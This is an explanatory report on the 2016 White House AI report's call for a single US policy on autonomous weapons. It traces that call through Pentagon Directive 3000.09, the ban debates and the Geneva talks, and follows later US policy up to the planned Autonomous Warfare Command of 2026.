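# The 2016 White House AI report on autonomous weapons, cybersecurity and international AI policy

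## What was the 2016 report, and what was US policy on autonomous weapons when it was written?

The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) is a White House report on how the US government should respond to advances in AI. It came out on 12 October 2016, in the last months of Barack Obama's presidency, and ranges over research, regulation, jobs, fairness and self-driving cars. Its final chapter, "Global Considerations and Security", covers diplomacy, computer security and weapons, and holds the last four of its 23 recommendations:

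- Recommendation 20: develop a government-wide strategy for international engagement on AI, with a list of topics to engage on and monitor.
- Recommendation 21: work more closely with foreign governments, international organizations, industry and academia on AI research.
- Recommendation 22: make agencies' plans account for the effect of AI on cybersecurity, and of cybersecurity on AI.
- Recommendation 23: complete a single, government-wide policy on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, consistent with international humanitarian law.

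The council coordinates science and technology policy across the executive branch. Its Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence, which had existed only since May 2016, developed the report. Ed Felten, a computer scientist and then deputy US chief technology officer, co-chaired the subcommittee with Michael Garris of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its members were twenty departments and agencies and seven White House offices. Many did purely civilian work, such as the Social Security Administration, but others worked on security, including the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, the CIA, the National Security Agency, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Council.

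To gather outside views, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) held five public workshops with universities and other partners between 24 May and 7 July, in Seattle, Washington, DC, Palo Alto, Pittsburgh and New York. More than 2,000 people attended in person. The workshops' themes were law and governance, social good, emerging topics, safety and control, and economic effects, and none focused on weapons. OSTP's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016), published on 27 June, invited written comments from the public of up to 2,000 words by 22 July. It drew 161 responses, which the White House (2016) released on 6 September. At least two respondents appear twice in the file OSTP published, so there were fewer respondents than responses.

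### The law of war and the Geneva talks

Under Recommendation 23, any weapons policy should be consistent with international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, which limits how armies may fight and whom they may attack. The National Science and Technology Council explained two IHL rules that come up in almost every argument about autonomous weapons, distinction and proportionality. Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct their operations only against the former. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker should expect would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

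An army might launch a weapon that searches an area for radar signals and dives on the first one it finds, which could come from a hospital roof. If the radar guides the hospital's own rescue helicopters, it is a civilian object, and the principle of distinction rules out the attack. If enemy troops have put an air-defence radar there, it is a military objective, and proportionality requires weighing the number of patients the explosion would probably kill against how much destroying this one radar would matter to the operation. Hospitals also have special protection under IHL, which makes the attack even harder to justify. The number of patients can't be determined from the radio signal the weapon detects, so either someone has to know enough about the area before launch, or the weapon has to be able to make the judgment itself.

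Governments were already discussing such weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that regulates particular kinds of weapon through separate protocols. By 2016 it had five protocols, on subjects such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its member states held three informal meetings of experts on "lethal autonomous weapon systems" (LAWS), in May 2014, April 2015 and April 2016, but did not agree on what the term meant. Because the talks were informal, they could not produce a treaty text. A review conference in December 2016, two months after the White House published its recommendations, was to decide whether and how to continue.

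### What the Pentagon's directive allowed

The United States had one public policy on autonomous weapons at the time, and it covered only the military. This was the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, usually called Directive 3000.09, which took effect on 21 November 2012. Ashton Carter signed it as deputy secretary of defense and had become secretary by 2016.

Its definitions depend on who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system is one that, after someone switches it on, can choose targets and attack them "without further intervention by a human operator". The category also covers supervised systems, where an operator can stop an attack but the weapon needs no approval to begin one. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It may perform other tasks by itself, such as finding and tracking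 possible targets, ranking the ones the operator has chosen, timing the shot and homing in on the target.

"Fire and forget" homing missiles also count as semi-autonomous if the crew uses tactics and procedures that make it as likely as possible that the seeker, when it switches on, will find only the targets the operator intended. The classification of the radar-hunting weapon in the example therefore depends on how it is used. It is semi-autonomous if it is fired at one known radar site, but it looks autonomous if it is sent to patrol a district for any radar that switches on, unless "every radar in the district" counts as a "specific target group", a phrase the department did not define.

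The Department of Defense set the same standard for both categories. Designers must make sure that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when a weapon uses force. The department also left "appropriate" undefined. The required level of judgment can vary by weapon, so the standard is looser than the "meaningful human control" that many campaigners and some states want for every use of force. The department kept the standard when it revised the directive in January 2023.

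Some weapons needed only the Pentagon's ordinary acquisition approvals:

- Semi-autonomous weapons qualified. Those on unmanned platforms had to meet an extra design rule: if the communications link fails or degrades, the system must not go on to attack targets that no authorized operator has selected.
- Human-supervised autonomous weapons qualified if they defended a manned base or platform against attacks that come very fast or in overwhelming numbers, and did not select humans as targets.
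- Autonomous weapons qualified if they applied only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, as some forms of electronic attack do.

Anything else needed approval from the under secretary of defense for policy, the under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, once before formal development and again before fielding. Before development, they had to judge whether the design would let commanders exercise appropriate judgment, and whether the system would finish an engagement in the time its operators intended or else stop or request human input. They also had to see safeguards against failure and tampering, a test plan and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they needed an assessment of the weapon's performance under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action, as well as adequate training, controls that trained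 operators could readily understand, clear procedures for switching functions off, and a completed legal review.

In cases of "urgent military operational need", the three officials could ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the requirements, except for the legal review. The directive did not cover cyber weapons, mines or unguided munitions.

### Moratorium or permission?

Readers disagreed about whether the policy was a prohibition. *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013), a joint paper by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, welcomed it as the first policy any country had announced on fully autonomous weapons and called it "in effect a moratorium" with possible waivers. The paper treated the exemption for non-lethal force as the general rule, under which a fully autonomous weapon may use only non-lethal force,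 and only against equipment. On this reading, the three senior officials' power to waive the prohibition is a loophole, and the urgent-need clause is a further loophole in the waiver process. In 2016, the National Science and Technology Council described the same policy as one that "neither prohibits nor encourages" development.

The directive's wording fits the council's description better. The paragraph on the three officials sets out an approval procedure and contains no ban for them to lift; the word "waiver" appears only in the urgent-need clause. Human Rights Watch and the clinic also credited the Pentagon with a stated intention not to pursue fully autonomous weapons in the near future, but the directive states no such intention. Still, "in effect" is a claim about practice. A programme manager who needs three busy senior officials to approve a weapon twice may well prefer to leave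 target selection to a human, and the procedure would then work much like a moratorium. The council's summary said that weapons able to select and engage targets with lethal force need senior review, but it left out the exemption for supervised defences, a class that Human Rights Watch illustrated with the Phalanx gun, which reacts automatically to incoming missiles.

Within a week of the directive, Gubrud (2012) published a gloomier reading in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, an article for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. At first glance, Gubrud saw a "stony rejection" of calls for a broad ban, and a presumption that the United States would develop and use such weapons. Gubrud quoted an instruction that commanders shall "use" autonomous systems in accordance with the directive. The full instruction, though, ties use to each weapon's design, testing, certification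 and operator training, so it reads more like a limit than an order. The presumption is harder to dismiss, because the directive sets out a two-stage approval process for such weapons, which would be unnecessary if the United States had ruled them out.

Human Rights Watch and the clinic also had practical objections. The policy did not specify whether one operator managing a dozen supervised weapons at once could be exercising an "appropriate" level of judgment. The Pentagon wanted tests against "adaptive adversaries", but an enemy who changes behaviour is very hard to reproduce on a test range. Officials could approve exports, after which the United States would lose exclusive control of the weapons. The policy was also temporary, since the department had to reissue it, cancel it or certify it as current within five years, or it would lapse in November 2022. The groups feared that by then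 the United States might have invested too much in the technology to give it up, or other countries might have pulled ahead.

Their last complaint bears most directly on Recommendation 23. The directive bound the Pentagon but not the CIA, which was carrying out its own drone strikes under undisclosed rules. The groups were unsure whether the agency could pay for fully autonomous weapons, but they saw nothing in the directive to stop it, and concluded that the policy should be "only a first step" towards a broader one for the whole US government. Three and a half years later, the National Science and Technology Council recommended a government-wide policy, with the CIA among the subcommittee's members. Unlike the council, Human Rights Watch and the clinic wanted an absolute prohibition in the US and a matching international treaty.

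### What outsiders told the White House in 2016

The Office of Science and Technology Policy had asked for comments on eleven topics, including legal questions and training data but not weapons. Some respondents raised weapons anyway. The National Science and Technology Council cited two comments as examples of the concern about lethal autonomous weapon systems, one from Human Rights Watch and one from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. Google submitted a separate comment, which does not mention weapons.

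Human Rights Watch, by then the coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, submitted a comment to OSTP that dealt only with autonomous weapons and asked the White House to support a pre-emptive ban on developing, producing and using fully autonomous ones. People read tone of voice and body language to tell a soldier from a civilian, or from a soldier who is surrendering, and the organization doubted that a robot could do the same. It also thought it highly unlikely that programmers could prepare a weapon for every situation in which it might have to weigh civilian harm against military gain. These objections weaken as machines improve, but the organization's argument about accountability does not depend on how well the machine performs. A weapon cannot form criminal intent or serve a sentence, and its commander could truthfully say that nobody foresaw the attack. Human Rights Watch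 concluded that criminal liability would probably reach only people who had set out to break the law with the weapon, and that in the United States the legal immunity of the military and its contractors would block most civil suits.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, asked the United States to support international agreements "to keep humans in the loop". The request appeared under the heading for additional information in the institute's revised comment, which OSTP published as Respondent 149. The institute worried more about an arms race than about the conduct of any single attack. It thought autonomous weapons, much like cyberattacks, might be hard to deter because they could be cheap to build, hard to trace and usable from far away at little risk. It conceded that enforcement would be weaker than for nuclear, biological or chemical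 weapons, but thought that even a weakly enforced agreement could slow the race. It also backed an open letter against *offensive* autonomous weapons. By Human Rights Watch's count, more than 1,000 roboticists and 3,000 AI researchers and other professionals had signed the letter since July 2015.

Erin Hahn and two colleagues at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, which does a great deal of research for the US military, approached the question from an engineering perspective. They shared part of the worry about accountability, writing in the OSTP file that negligence law depends on what a maker could have foreseen, and that AI systems may behave in ways their creators did not foresee. They did not propose a ban, and wanted technical experts involved early to keep the discussion on actual risks.

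Their colleague David Scheidt offered a formula for when a machine should decide instead of a remote human operator:

D = C × U / I

D is the difficulty of the command problem, C its complexity, U the rate at which unexpected things happen, and I the rate at which a remote controller can exchange and process information. The higher D is, the more likely an AI-enabled machine is to outperform one under human control. The comment gives no measurements for the formula. In war, jamming pushes I towards zero, which makes D rise sharply, and Scheidt listed unmanned military vehicles in jammed areas among the jobs that only AI can manage. He was writing about vehicles in general and did not discuss targets. But the Department of Defense forbade a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform to pick new targets when its link was lost, and a developer who wanted a lethal weapon to do so had to take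 the design to the three senior officials.

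## What did the report say about autonomous weapons, and how did arms control observers see it?

In the 2016 report's two-page section on weapons, the National Science and Technology Council pointed out that the United States had included autonomy in some weapons for decades, and argued that this may make military operations more precise, safer and "more humane". Its two examples were precision-guided munitions, which need fewer shots and do less damage around the target, and remotely piloted vehicles, which keep crews out of danger.

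Neither guided bombs nor drones pick their own targets. A person chooses where the bomb goes, and a pilot on the ground controls the drone. Further down the page, the council itself distinguished drones from lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), complaining that some governments in Geneva had confused the two. That complaint was fair, but it means that the benefits of drones can't count as evidence for weapons that work without a pilot. The Phalanx gun would have been a closer precedent because it selects its own targets, although those targets are missiles.

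The council also wrote that moving away from direct human control "involves some risks" and can raise legal and ethical questions, but it did not list them. It said the government should keep complying with IHL when using any weapon, autonomous or otherwise. The government should also keep taking "appropriate steps" against proliferation and work out standards with partners and allies, though the council named no steps or standards.

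The report gave a curt account of the Geneva talks. It said some governments had concentrated on AI, "robot armies" or "meaningful human control", a term the council called undefined. The US priority had been to repeat that all weapons must comply with international humanitarian law. For the same reason, American diplomats kept bringing up weapons reviews, the legal checks a state makes before it adopts a new weapon.

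The council also suggested that non-lethal uses of AI "may turn out to be the most important" for the Department of Defense. It listed logistics, maintenance, evacuating the wounded, personnel management, cyber-defence, intelligence analysis and non-lethal ways of guarding people and bases. Most military AI software may well go to these uses, but intelligence analysis is an odd fit for the list because it can lead to killing. If a program marks a building as a probable command post, an officer with thirty seconds to decide whether to attack may simply act on that result.

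### The promised policy

The council described the coming weapons policy in two ways. In Recommendation 23 and the executive summary, it included both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons and named only one standard, international humanitarian law. Just above the recommendation, it mentioned only autonomous weapons and described discussions towards a policy "consistent with shared human values, national security interests, and international and domestic obligations".

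A lawyer can argue that a policy breaks international humanitarian law (IHL). Nobody can check a policy against "shared human values" in the same way, and an official can cite national security interests as easily for keeping a weapon as for giving it up. The longer wording still covers IHL, which is among the country's international obligations, but makes it one consideration among several. That wording could have supported a strict policy based on the values or a loose one based on the interests.

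Even the firmer wording settles little. A complete ban on autonomous weapons would be consistent with IHL, and so, in the government's view, would the Pentagon's existing directive extended to the CIA. The council didn't choose between them. It didn't define LAWS, propose a ban or moratorium, or put any agency in charge; Recommendation 23 is addressed to "the U.S. Government". It also set no deadline for the weapons policy, although a presidential election was less than four weeks away. Recommendation 15, by contrast, asked the Executive Office of the President to publish a follow-on report about AI and jobs by the end of the year.

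### Is existing law enough?

The council did not explicitly say that autonomous weapons required no new law, but it proposed none and in effect advised applying existing law. Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016), written with the Harvard clinic for the review conference that December, answers sixteen objections to a ban, and several of its answers concern this position.

One objection is about timing. A commander has to judge proportionality by the conditions at the moment of attack, and Human Rights Watch argued that launching a fully autonomous weapon is a different decision from attacking. Suppose a commander launches a radar-hunting weapon at noon, when the streets around an enemy radar are empty, and it strikes at four, when they are full of refugees. No human has judged whether an attack at four is proportionate. The commander has relied on the programmers' predictions of how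 the weapon would behave, and the programmers could not have foreseen every situation.

Another reply is that IHL mostly governs how armies use weapons, whereas a treaty could also forbid states to develop and produce them. That would keep the weapons away from governments and armed groups that ignore IHL. Defenders of autonomous weapons had proposed confining them to places with few civilians, such as deserts or the deep sea. Human Rights Watch answered that supporters of cluster munitions had also cited the example of a lone military target in a desert, but armies then used the munitions in populated areas in Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. This is a good argument because it relies on what armies have done rather than on a forecast about software.

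Human Rights Watch was also sceptical of weapons reviews, on which the United States relied heavily. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to conduct them, but the organization counted fewer than thirty states known to have a procedure. No outside body monitors the results. No state was known to have released information about a review that rejected a weapon, or to have halted a weapon because it failed one. This is weak evidence that reviews are lax, since they are secret and designers may drop a doubtful feature before the lawyers see it. But the secrecy also makes reviews hard to rely on, because outsiders can't tell a strict one from a lax one. In April 2016 the United States had proposed that the states in Geneva write a non-binding document describing a thorough review process. Human Rights Watch thought better reviews were worthwhile but saw the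 proposal as a distraction from the weapons themselves.

International law also recognises something like the council's "shared human values". Where no treaty applies, the Martens Clause keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Human Rights Watch argued that the clause applies to autonomous weapons and supports a ban. Its evidence included a 2013 survey in which 68% of Americans with a view on the subject opposed the move towards such weapons. Critics regard the clause as only a way to fill rare gaps in the law. An opinion poll is also weak support for a legal rule. However, the clause did influence the 1995 protocol that banned blinding lasers before any army had used them widely.

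Sauer (2016), in *Stopping 'Killer Robots'*, put more weight on stability between states. The article appeared that October in *Arms Control Today*, the magazine of the Arms Control Association. Sauer was a political scientist at the Bundeswehr University in Munich and a member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. Sauer feared that two opposing swarms of weapons would interact in harmful ways that nobody foresaw, as stock-trading algorithms already have. Neither side could test the encounter in advance, and a crisis might become a war faster than people could step in. International humanitarian law offers little help, because a war could start this way even if every strike respected distinction and proportionality.

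Sauer also quoted Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, who said in March 2016 that the United States "will not delegate lethal authority for a machine to make a decision". Work made an exception for things that happen faster than humans can react, such as cyber and electronic warfare, and added that the country might have to reconsider if a rival was more willing to delegate. American restraint therefore depended on other countries' restraint, which is a reason to want a treaty, but a treaty would be hard to enforce. Sauer called a verifiable ban the best outcome, but conceded that making a weapon fully autonomous may only require changing a software setting, and that inspectors would need a new way to check that setting.

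The best-known reply to the ban campaign was that campaigners mistook the limits of current machines for permanent ones. In its *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, told delegates in Geneva that arguments for a ban based on current technology "make little sense". It argued that if sensors and software let a self-driving car avoid pedestrians, they might one day help a weapon avoid civilians.

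The National Science and Technology Council's chapter on the state of AI has evidence for both sides. On a standard image-recognition test where people err about 5% of the time, the best program's error rate fell from 26% in 2011 to 3.5% in 2015. But the council also reported that people can construct images that look like random noise but that a trained program will confidently label as a particular object. This weakness matters more for weapons than for self-driving cars, because enemies will try to fool a weapon, while pedestrians seldom try to fool a car.

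The CNAS reply is strong against the claim that machines can't tell soldiers from civilians, because that claim is a forecast and may turn out wrong. The reply doesn't weaken the worries about accountability or runaway escalation, or the moral objection that a machine should not decide to kill a person however well it aims. CNAS also wanted limits on autonomy. It said humans should have enough information about the weapon, the target and the context, enough time to decide whether an attack is lawful, and the ability to stop when the weapon is no longer appropriate. It did not think this required watching the weapon in real time, which operators of cruise missiles can't always do either. CNAS and Human Rights Watch therefore agreed that people must stay involved in lethal force, but disagreed about whether a human has to judge each attack or may set the limits beforehand, and about whether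 to put the answer in a treaty.

### What would make human control "meaningful"?

The council had a point when it called meaningful human control undefined. In Moscow in September 2016, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2016) argued that negotiators should decide whether they want to ban or restrict the weapons before writing a legal definition to fit, and that a general concept would do until then. But the campaign's general concept was of weapons that operate "without meaningful human control", which relied on the same undefined term.

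Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, did more to fill the phrase in. Heather Roff was a political scientist at Arizona State University and Oxford, and Richard Moyes ran Article 36, the British group that had introduced the term in 2013. Their briefing paper for the April talks starts from two premises: most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all, and a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer says so, without understanding why, is not in control either. "Meaningful", Roff and Moyes wrote, merely marks the place where governments still have to work out what form of control is necessary. They proposed four elements:

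- **Predictable, reliable and transparent technology.** The weapon behaves as expected within known limits, fails safely, and lets its operator find out why it did what it did.
- **Accurate information for the user.** The operator knows what outcome the attack is for, how the weapon works, and what else is in the area where it will operate.
- **Timely action and intervention.** A person starts the weapon while the information is still fresh, and something can interrupt it.
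- **Accountability.** Identifiable people answer for the result, including those who built and supplied the system.

These turn one adjective into questions an official can ask about a particular weapon. The radar-hunting weapon does fairly well if a crew fires it at one known site a few minutes away. If it circles over a city for two days, the crew's knowledge of the area becomes outdated and the crew is less able to predict the result, even though the weapon is the same.

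The paper also has the most interesting argument against relying on existing law alone. IHL requires people to take precautions for each attack, but it doesn't fix how large an "attack" may be or how long it may last. Suppose a commander sends out a hundred weapons to destroy every radar in a province over a week and calls it one attack. The commander makes one legal judgement where older weapons would have required dozens, so the law secures less human judgement even though nobody has broken or changed a rule. Roff and Moyes wanted a requirement of meaningful human control to stop the definition of an attack from being stretched in this way. They placed it at the tactical level, so that a general's approval of the overall campaign would not be enough, and a weapon could not move from one attack to the next without a human order.

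They gave no thresholds for any of the elements and said that drawing the line would be a political choice. They also left the boundaries of a single attack uncertain. Under the third element, the timely intervention may come from "another system, process, or human", which would let one machine supervise another. A diplomat could still object that the standard is imprecise.

But an American diplomat was badly placed to do so, because the Pentagon's own standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", was just as undefined. Sauer noticed a difference between the two phrases that matters more than their vagueness. Officials could decide that in some circumstances the appropriate level of judgment is none, but it is hard to see how control could be meaningful if there were none.

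### Reactions to the 2016 report

All these criticisms addressed US policy in general or the Pentagon's directive. The weapons section of the White House report received few direct responses, mostly from people outside arms control. Neither Human Rights Watch nor the Future of Life Institute seems to have published a reply to the finished report.

Some journalists noticed the section at once. FedScoop's *White House unveils new goals for AI* (2016), from a news site about government technology, mentioned the government-wide weapons policy in its first sentence. The technology site VentureBeat published a satire on the day of release. It mocked the council for discussing lethal robots in the tone of an office memo about queues at the vehicle-licensing counter, and for committing to hold meetings about how to structure meetings. Part of the joke rests on a misreading, because VentureBeat described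 some states as building robot armies when the council had said they were talking about them. In its best line, the satire suggested that the United States could control proliferation most easily by not making the weapons at all. That is roughly the campaigners' position, and the council had not explained why it preferred another.

The Sociable's *White House report blends ethical AI practice with military applications* (2016) found it ironic that the government wanted both ethics training for AI students and better-organized weapons in the same document. Mlot's *White House* (2016), a PCMag story with "don't worry about killer robots" in its headline, did not discuss the weapons section. Neither did *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of very advanced AI. It called the result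 "very promising" because the council had taken long-term risk seriously enough to recommend research on it.

Two academic reviews briefly discussed weapons. In *Review of "Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence"*, Bundy (2017), an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, recommended the report as balanced but complained that it avoided some of the hardest questions. Bundy wrote in November 2016 that the council had not discussed autonomous weapons in detail and had left them to a follow-on report. Bundy was right that the report lacked a detailed discussion, but wrong that the follow-on report would provide one. That report was about jobs, and the council had promised only a policy on weapons.

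In *Artificial Intelligence and the 'Good Society'*, dated 23 December 2016, Cath, Wachter and colleagues (2017) compared the White House document with reports from the European Parliament and the British House of Commons. They judged that a weapons policy consistent with IHL "falls short of being fully satisfactory", because the council itself had admitted that many ethical dilemmas were unresolved. They wanted the government to say which values should steer the technology and to explain how autonomous weapons fitted into its view of future war. Their supporting argument, though, was about cyber conflict, where they thought Cold War ideas of deterrence would fail. Their criticism needs an example of an autonomous weapon that obeys IHL and still does something wrong, but they did not work through one.

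### The review conference of December 2016

The CCW held its review conference in Geneva from 12 to 16 December. *Humanitarian arms control regimes*, a chapter by Davis, Boulanin and colleagues in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, described how informal talks in April had prepared for it. The German chairman, Michael Biontino, had found a general understanding that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist, and that IHL would apply to them if they did. He also saw an emerging view that delegating life-and-death decisions to a machine would be morally unacceptable. The April meeting recommended that the conference consider setting up a Group of Governmental Experts, a formal body open to every member state.

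Russia was the only state to object, arguing that a formal group was premature before states had agreed on a definition. Because the CCW works by consensus, Russia could have blocked the plan, but it relented. The conference gave the group ten days of meetings in 2017. The group's suggested tasks included identifying the characteristics of LAWS and drafting a working definition.

Five Latin American states endorsed a ban at the conference, bringing the number of states in favour to nineteen. China circulated its first position paper on the subject. Davis and colleagues reported that China saw considerable uncertainty about whether existing law was adequate and supported a binding instrument on the use of such weapons, modelled on the blinding-laser protocol. No other permanent member of the UN Security Council had argued for new law. Human Rights Watch wanted a treaty to go further, because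 one that covered only use would leave states free to develop and build the weapons.

The United States, Britain and France backed the expert group but wanted it to concentrate on sharing best practices and on making legal reviews more transparent. Sauer had listed a non-binding code of this kind among the possible outcomes in Geneva, below a ban and binding limits but above no result. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Moving forward in 2016*, which does not mention the White House document, called the three governments "unambitious".

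## Did the United States ever adopt a single policy on autonomous weapons?

None of the main public documents that followed the 2016 report is the single, government-wide policy on autonomous weapons that Recommendation 23 called for. The National Science and Technology Council said the government was discussing such a policy, but it published the recommendation only a hundred days before Barack Obama handed over to Donald Trump. Officials may still have completed a policy, then or later, without making it public. The council didn't ask the government to publish it, and rules for the CIA are often secret.

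Four later documents address some of the same issues. A document would fulfill the recommendation only if it bound every agency that might use autonomous weapons, including the CIA, and required compliance with international humanitarian law (IHL).

| Document | Whom it addresses | Does it cover the CIA? | Does it require compliance with IHL? | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final report of the National Security Commission on AI (March 2021) | The president and Congress | Only as advice | It treats IHL as the standard | No |
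| Revised Directive 3000.09 (January 2023) | The Department of Defense | No | Yes | Yes, inside the department |
| US political declaration on military AI (2023) | The armed forces of states that endorse it | No | Yes | No |
| National security memorandum on AI and its framework (October 2024) | Agencies that use AI in national security systems | Yes | Yes, as part of the law agencies must follow | Yes, until a president replaces them |

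### The revised directive

The Department of Defense issued a directive on autonomous weapons in 2012, followed by versions dated 8 May 2017 and 25 January 2023. Each version set policy only for the department, including its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency. None covered the CIA, which is outside the department.

Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, called the 2023 text the first major update since 2012. Paul Scharre had led the Pentagon working group that drafted the original and was now director of studies at the Center for a New American Security. The new version has 24 pages instead of 15, but Breaking Defense, a trade news site, reported that it imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. Much of the added text explains the procedure. A full-page flowchart shows officials the decisions in order, and a new Autonomous Weapon Systems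 Working Group acts as a clearinghouse for programmes that need approval.

The 2023 text kept the review by three senior officials but changed who takes part. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff replaced the chairman. The under secretary for research and engineering now joins the review before development, and the under secretary for acquisition joins the one before fielding. The Department of Defense also widened the exemption for supervised defensive weapons, which had covered only those protecting manned bases and platforms. It now includes weapons that defend unmanned vehicles and vessels, as long as they engage objects and not people. A gun that shoots down missiles aimed at an unmanned ship now needs only the ordinary approvals, but a weapon that patrols a city for any radar that switches on still has to go to the senior officials.

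The Department of Defense also required weapons that use AI to follow the ethical principles it had adopted in 2020. The most concrete principle for weapons is that operators must be able to disengage or deactivate a system that starts to behave in unintended ways.

Human Rights Watch (2023) thought the revision did not radically change the policy and was an inadequate response to the dangers. It also noted that, as of 2019, no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. This partly supports its older view that the directive worked as a moratorium. But developers may have kept a person in charge of selecting targets for other reasons, or the Pentagon may have kept a review secret. If uncertainty about the procedure deterred developers, the flowchart and the working group have weakened that deterrent.

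The 2023 text still appears to be current in December 2026. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued in July that its definitions need an update because the Pentagon is pushing to put AI in weapons while people still disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means. Under the current definitions, if software watches video from forty drones and puts three vehicles on a list, and an officer approves all three within seconds, the officer has formally selected them. The system then counts as semi-autonomous at most and avoids senior review, although the software did nearly all of the selecting.

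### Advice, a declaration and a memorandum

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work was vice chairman. As deputy secretary of defense in 2016, Work had said that the country might have to reconsider its restraint if a rival showed less. In its final report of March 2021, the commission advised against a global ban on autonomous weapons. It doubted that states could agree on a definition or verify compliance, and it expected Russia and China to ignore any commitment they made.

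The commission thought such weapons could comply with IHL if they had been properly designed and tested and a human commander or operator had authorized their use. It didn't require the human to judge each attack, so a commander's authorization at launch would cover whatever the weapon struck hours later. Human Rights Watch had objected to this situation in 2016. The commission was much firmer about nuclear weapons. It wanted the United States to affirm that only humans may authorize their use, and to seek the same promise from Russia and China.

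In February 2023, three weeks after the Pentagon revised its directive, the State Department presented a *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* at a summit in The Hague. States that endorse it accept that military AI must comply with international law. They also say they will carry out legal reviews, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses such as weapons, test their systems, and keep the ability to switch them off. More than fifty states had endorsed it by the end of 2024. The February version also included a provision that states should keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons, but the State Department dropped this from the final text in November 2023.

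The declaration resembles an international version of the directive. Like the directive, it doesn't cover a civilian intelligence agency with armed drones, because it is addressed to states' "military organizations". Campaigners objected that it was no substitute for a treaty, since it didn't prohibit any weapon or bind any state. American officials could answer that dozens of governments had accepted some standards within two years, while the Geneva talks had spent a decade without producing a treaty. That is a fair point about speed, but the states signed up quickly partly because they had to commit to so little. A government can also abandon the declaration without any formal step, because it has no legal force.

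Joe Biden's national security memorandum on AI, issued on 24 October 2024, came closest to the scope proposed in Recommendation 23. Its accompanying framework binds the intelligence agencies as well as the Pentagon. It forbids agencies to use AI to remove the human from decisions critical to the president's choice to start or stop using nuclear weapons. For other high-impact uses, it requires precautions such as testing and human oversight.

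But the framework deals with AI in general and has no approval procedure like the Pentagon's for autonomous weapons. It would also leave out some autonomous weapons. A missile that dives on the first radar signal matching a stored pattern, for example, can select and engage a target by itself but may contain nothing an engineer would call AI. The council had asked for a policy on autonomy in weapons, regardless of the technology used.

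Any president can also cancel or replace the memorandum without Congress. In January 2025 Trump revoked the executive order in which Biden had called for the memorandum, but this did not in itself cancel it.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Public policy contained no general prohibition on fully autonomous weapons in early 2026. One of the stricter limits came from a supplier, Anthropic, which refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models in such weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough to power a weapon without human oversight.

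The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for every lawful purpose. Officials said that the law and the department's own policies already governed such uses, and that a private company should not have a veto over military operations. On 27 February 2026 the Pentagon rejected Anthropic's terms. Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in March. In the first rulings, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but an appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend a related designation.

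Elected governments, not software firms, should decide how a country fights, so the Pentagon's argument is strong in principle. It would be stronger if the government had settled more of its policy on autonomous weapons. "Every lawful purpose" includes fully autonomous weapons, since the directive permits them after senior review and the United States accepts no treaty against them. Anthropic's refusal could not substitute for a national policy, because it covered only one company's models and the Pentagon could buy from a competitor.

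### A command for autonomous warfare

Meanwhile the Pentagon has been reorganizing to use far more unmanned weapons. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, described a one-page memo of 30 November that set out the timetable. The department intends to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January and to have the command in initial operation by 1 October 2027.

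Congress must authorize any new unified combatant command. The memo's two signatories, who lead the project, planned to confer with Congress by the end of December about special powers over purchasing and personnel. They said that if Congress did not pass legislation, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Vincent quoted a mission statement about building affordable unmanned systems in large numbers and "winning the cost exchange", which means making an enemy spend more to destroy a drone than the drone cost.

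Many of these drones will have human pilots, and the command's name doesn't change what the directive requires of the others. The number of drones may put pressure on the directive, though, because piloting ten thousand at once would require ten thousand trained pilots and a reliable radio link to each drone, which nobody can provide. A commander without enough pilots or reliable links has a practical reason to let the drones choose targets. The 2012 review procedure suited a few large programmes that took years to develop, and three senior officials would find it harder to apply to cheap weapons whose software changes every few weeks.

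### The talks in Geneva and New York

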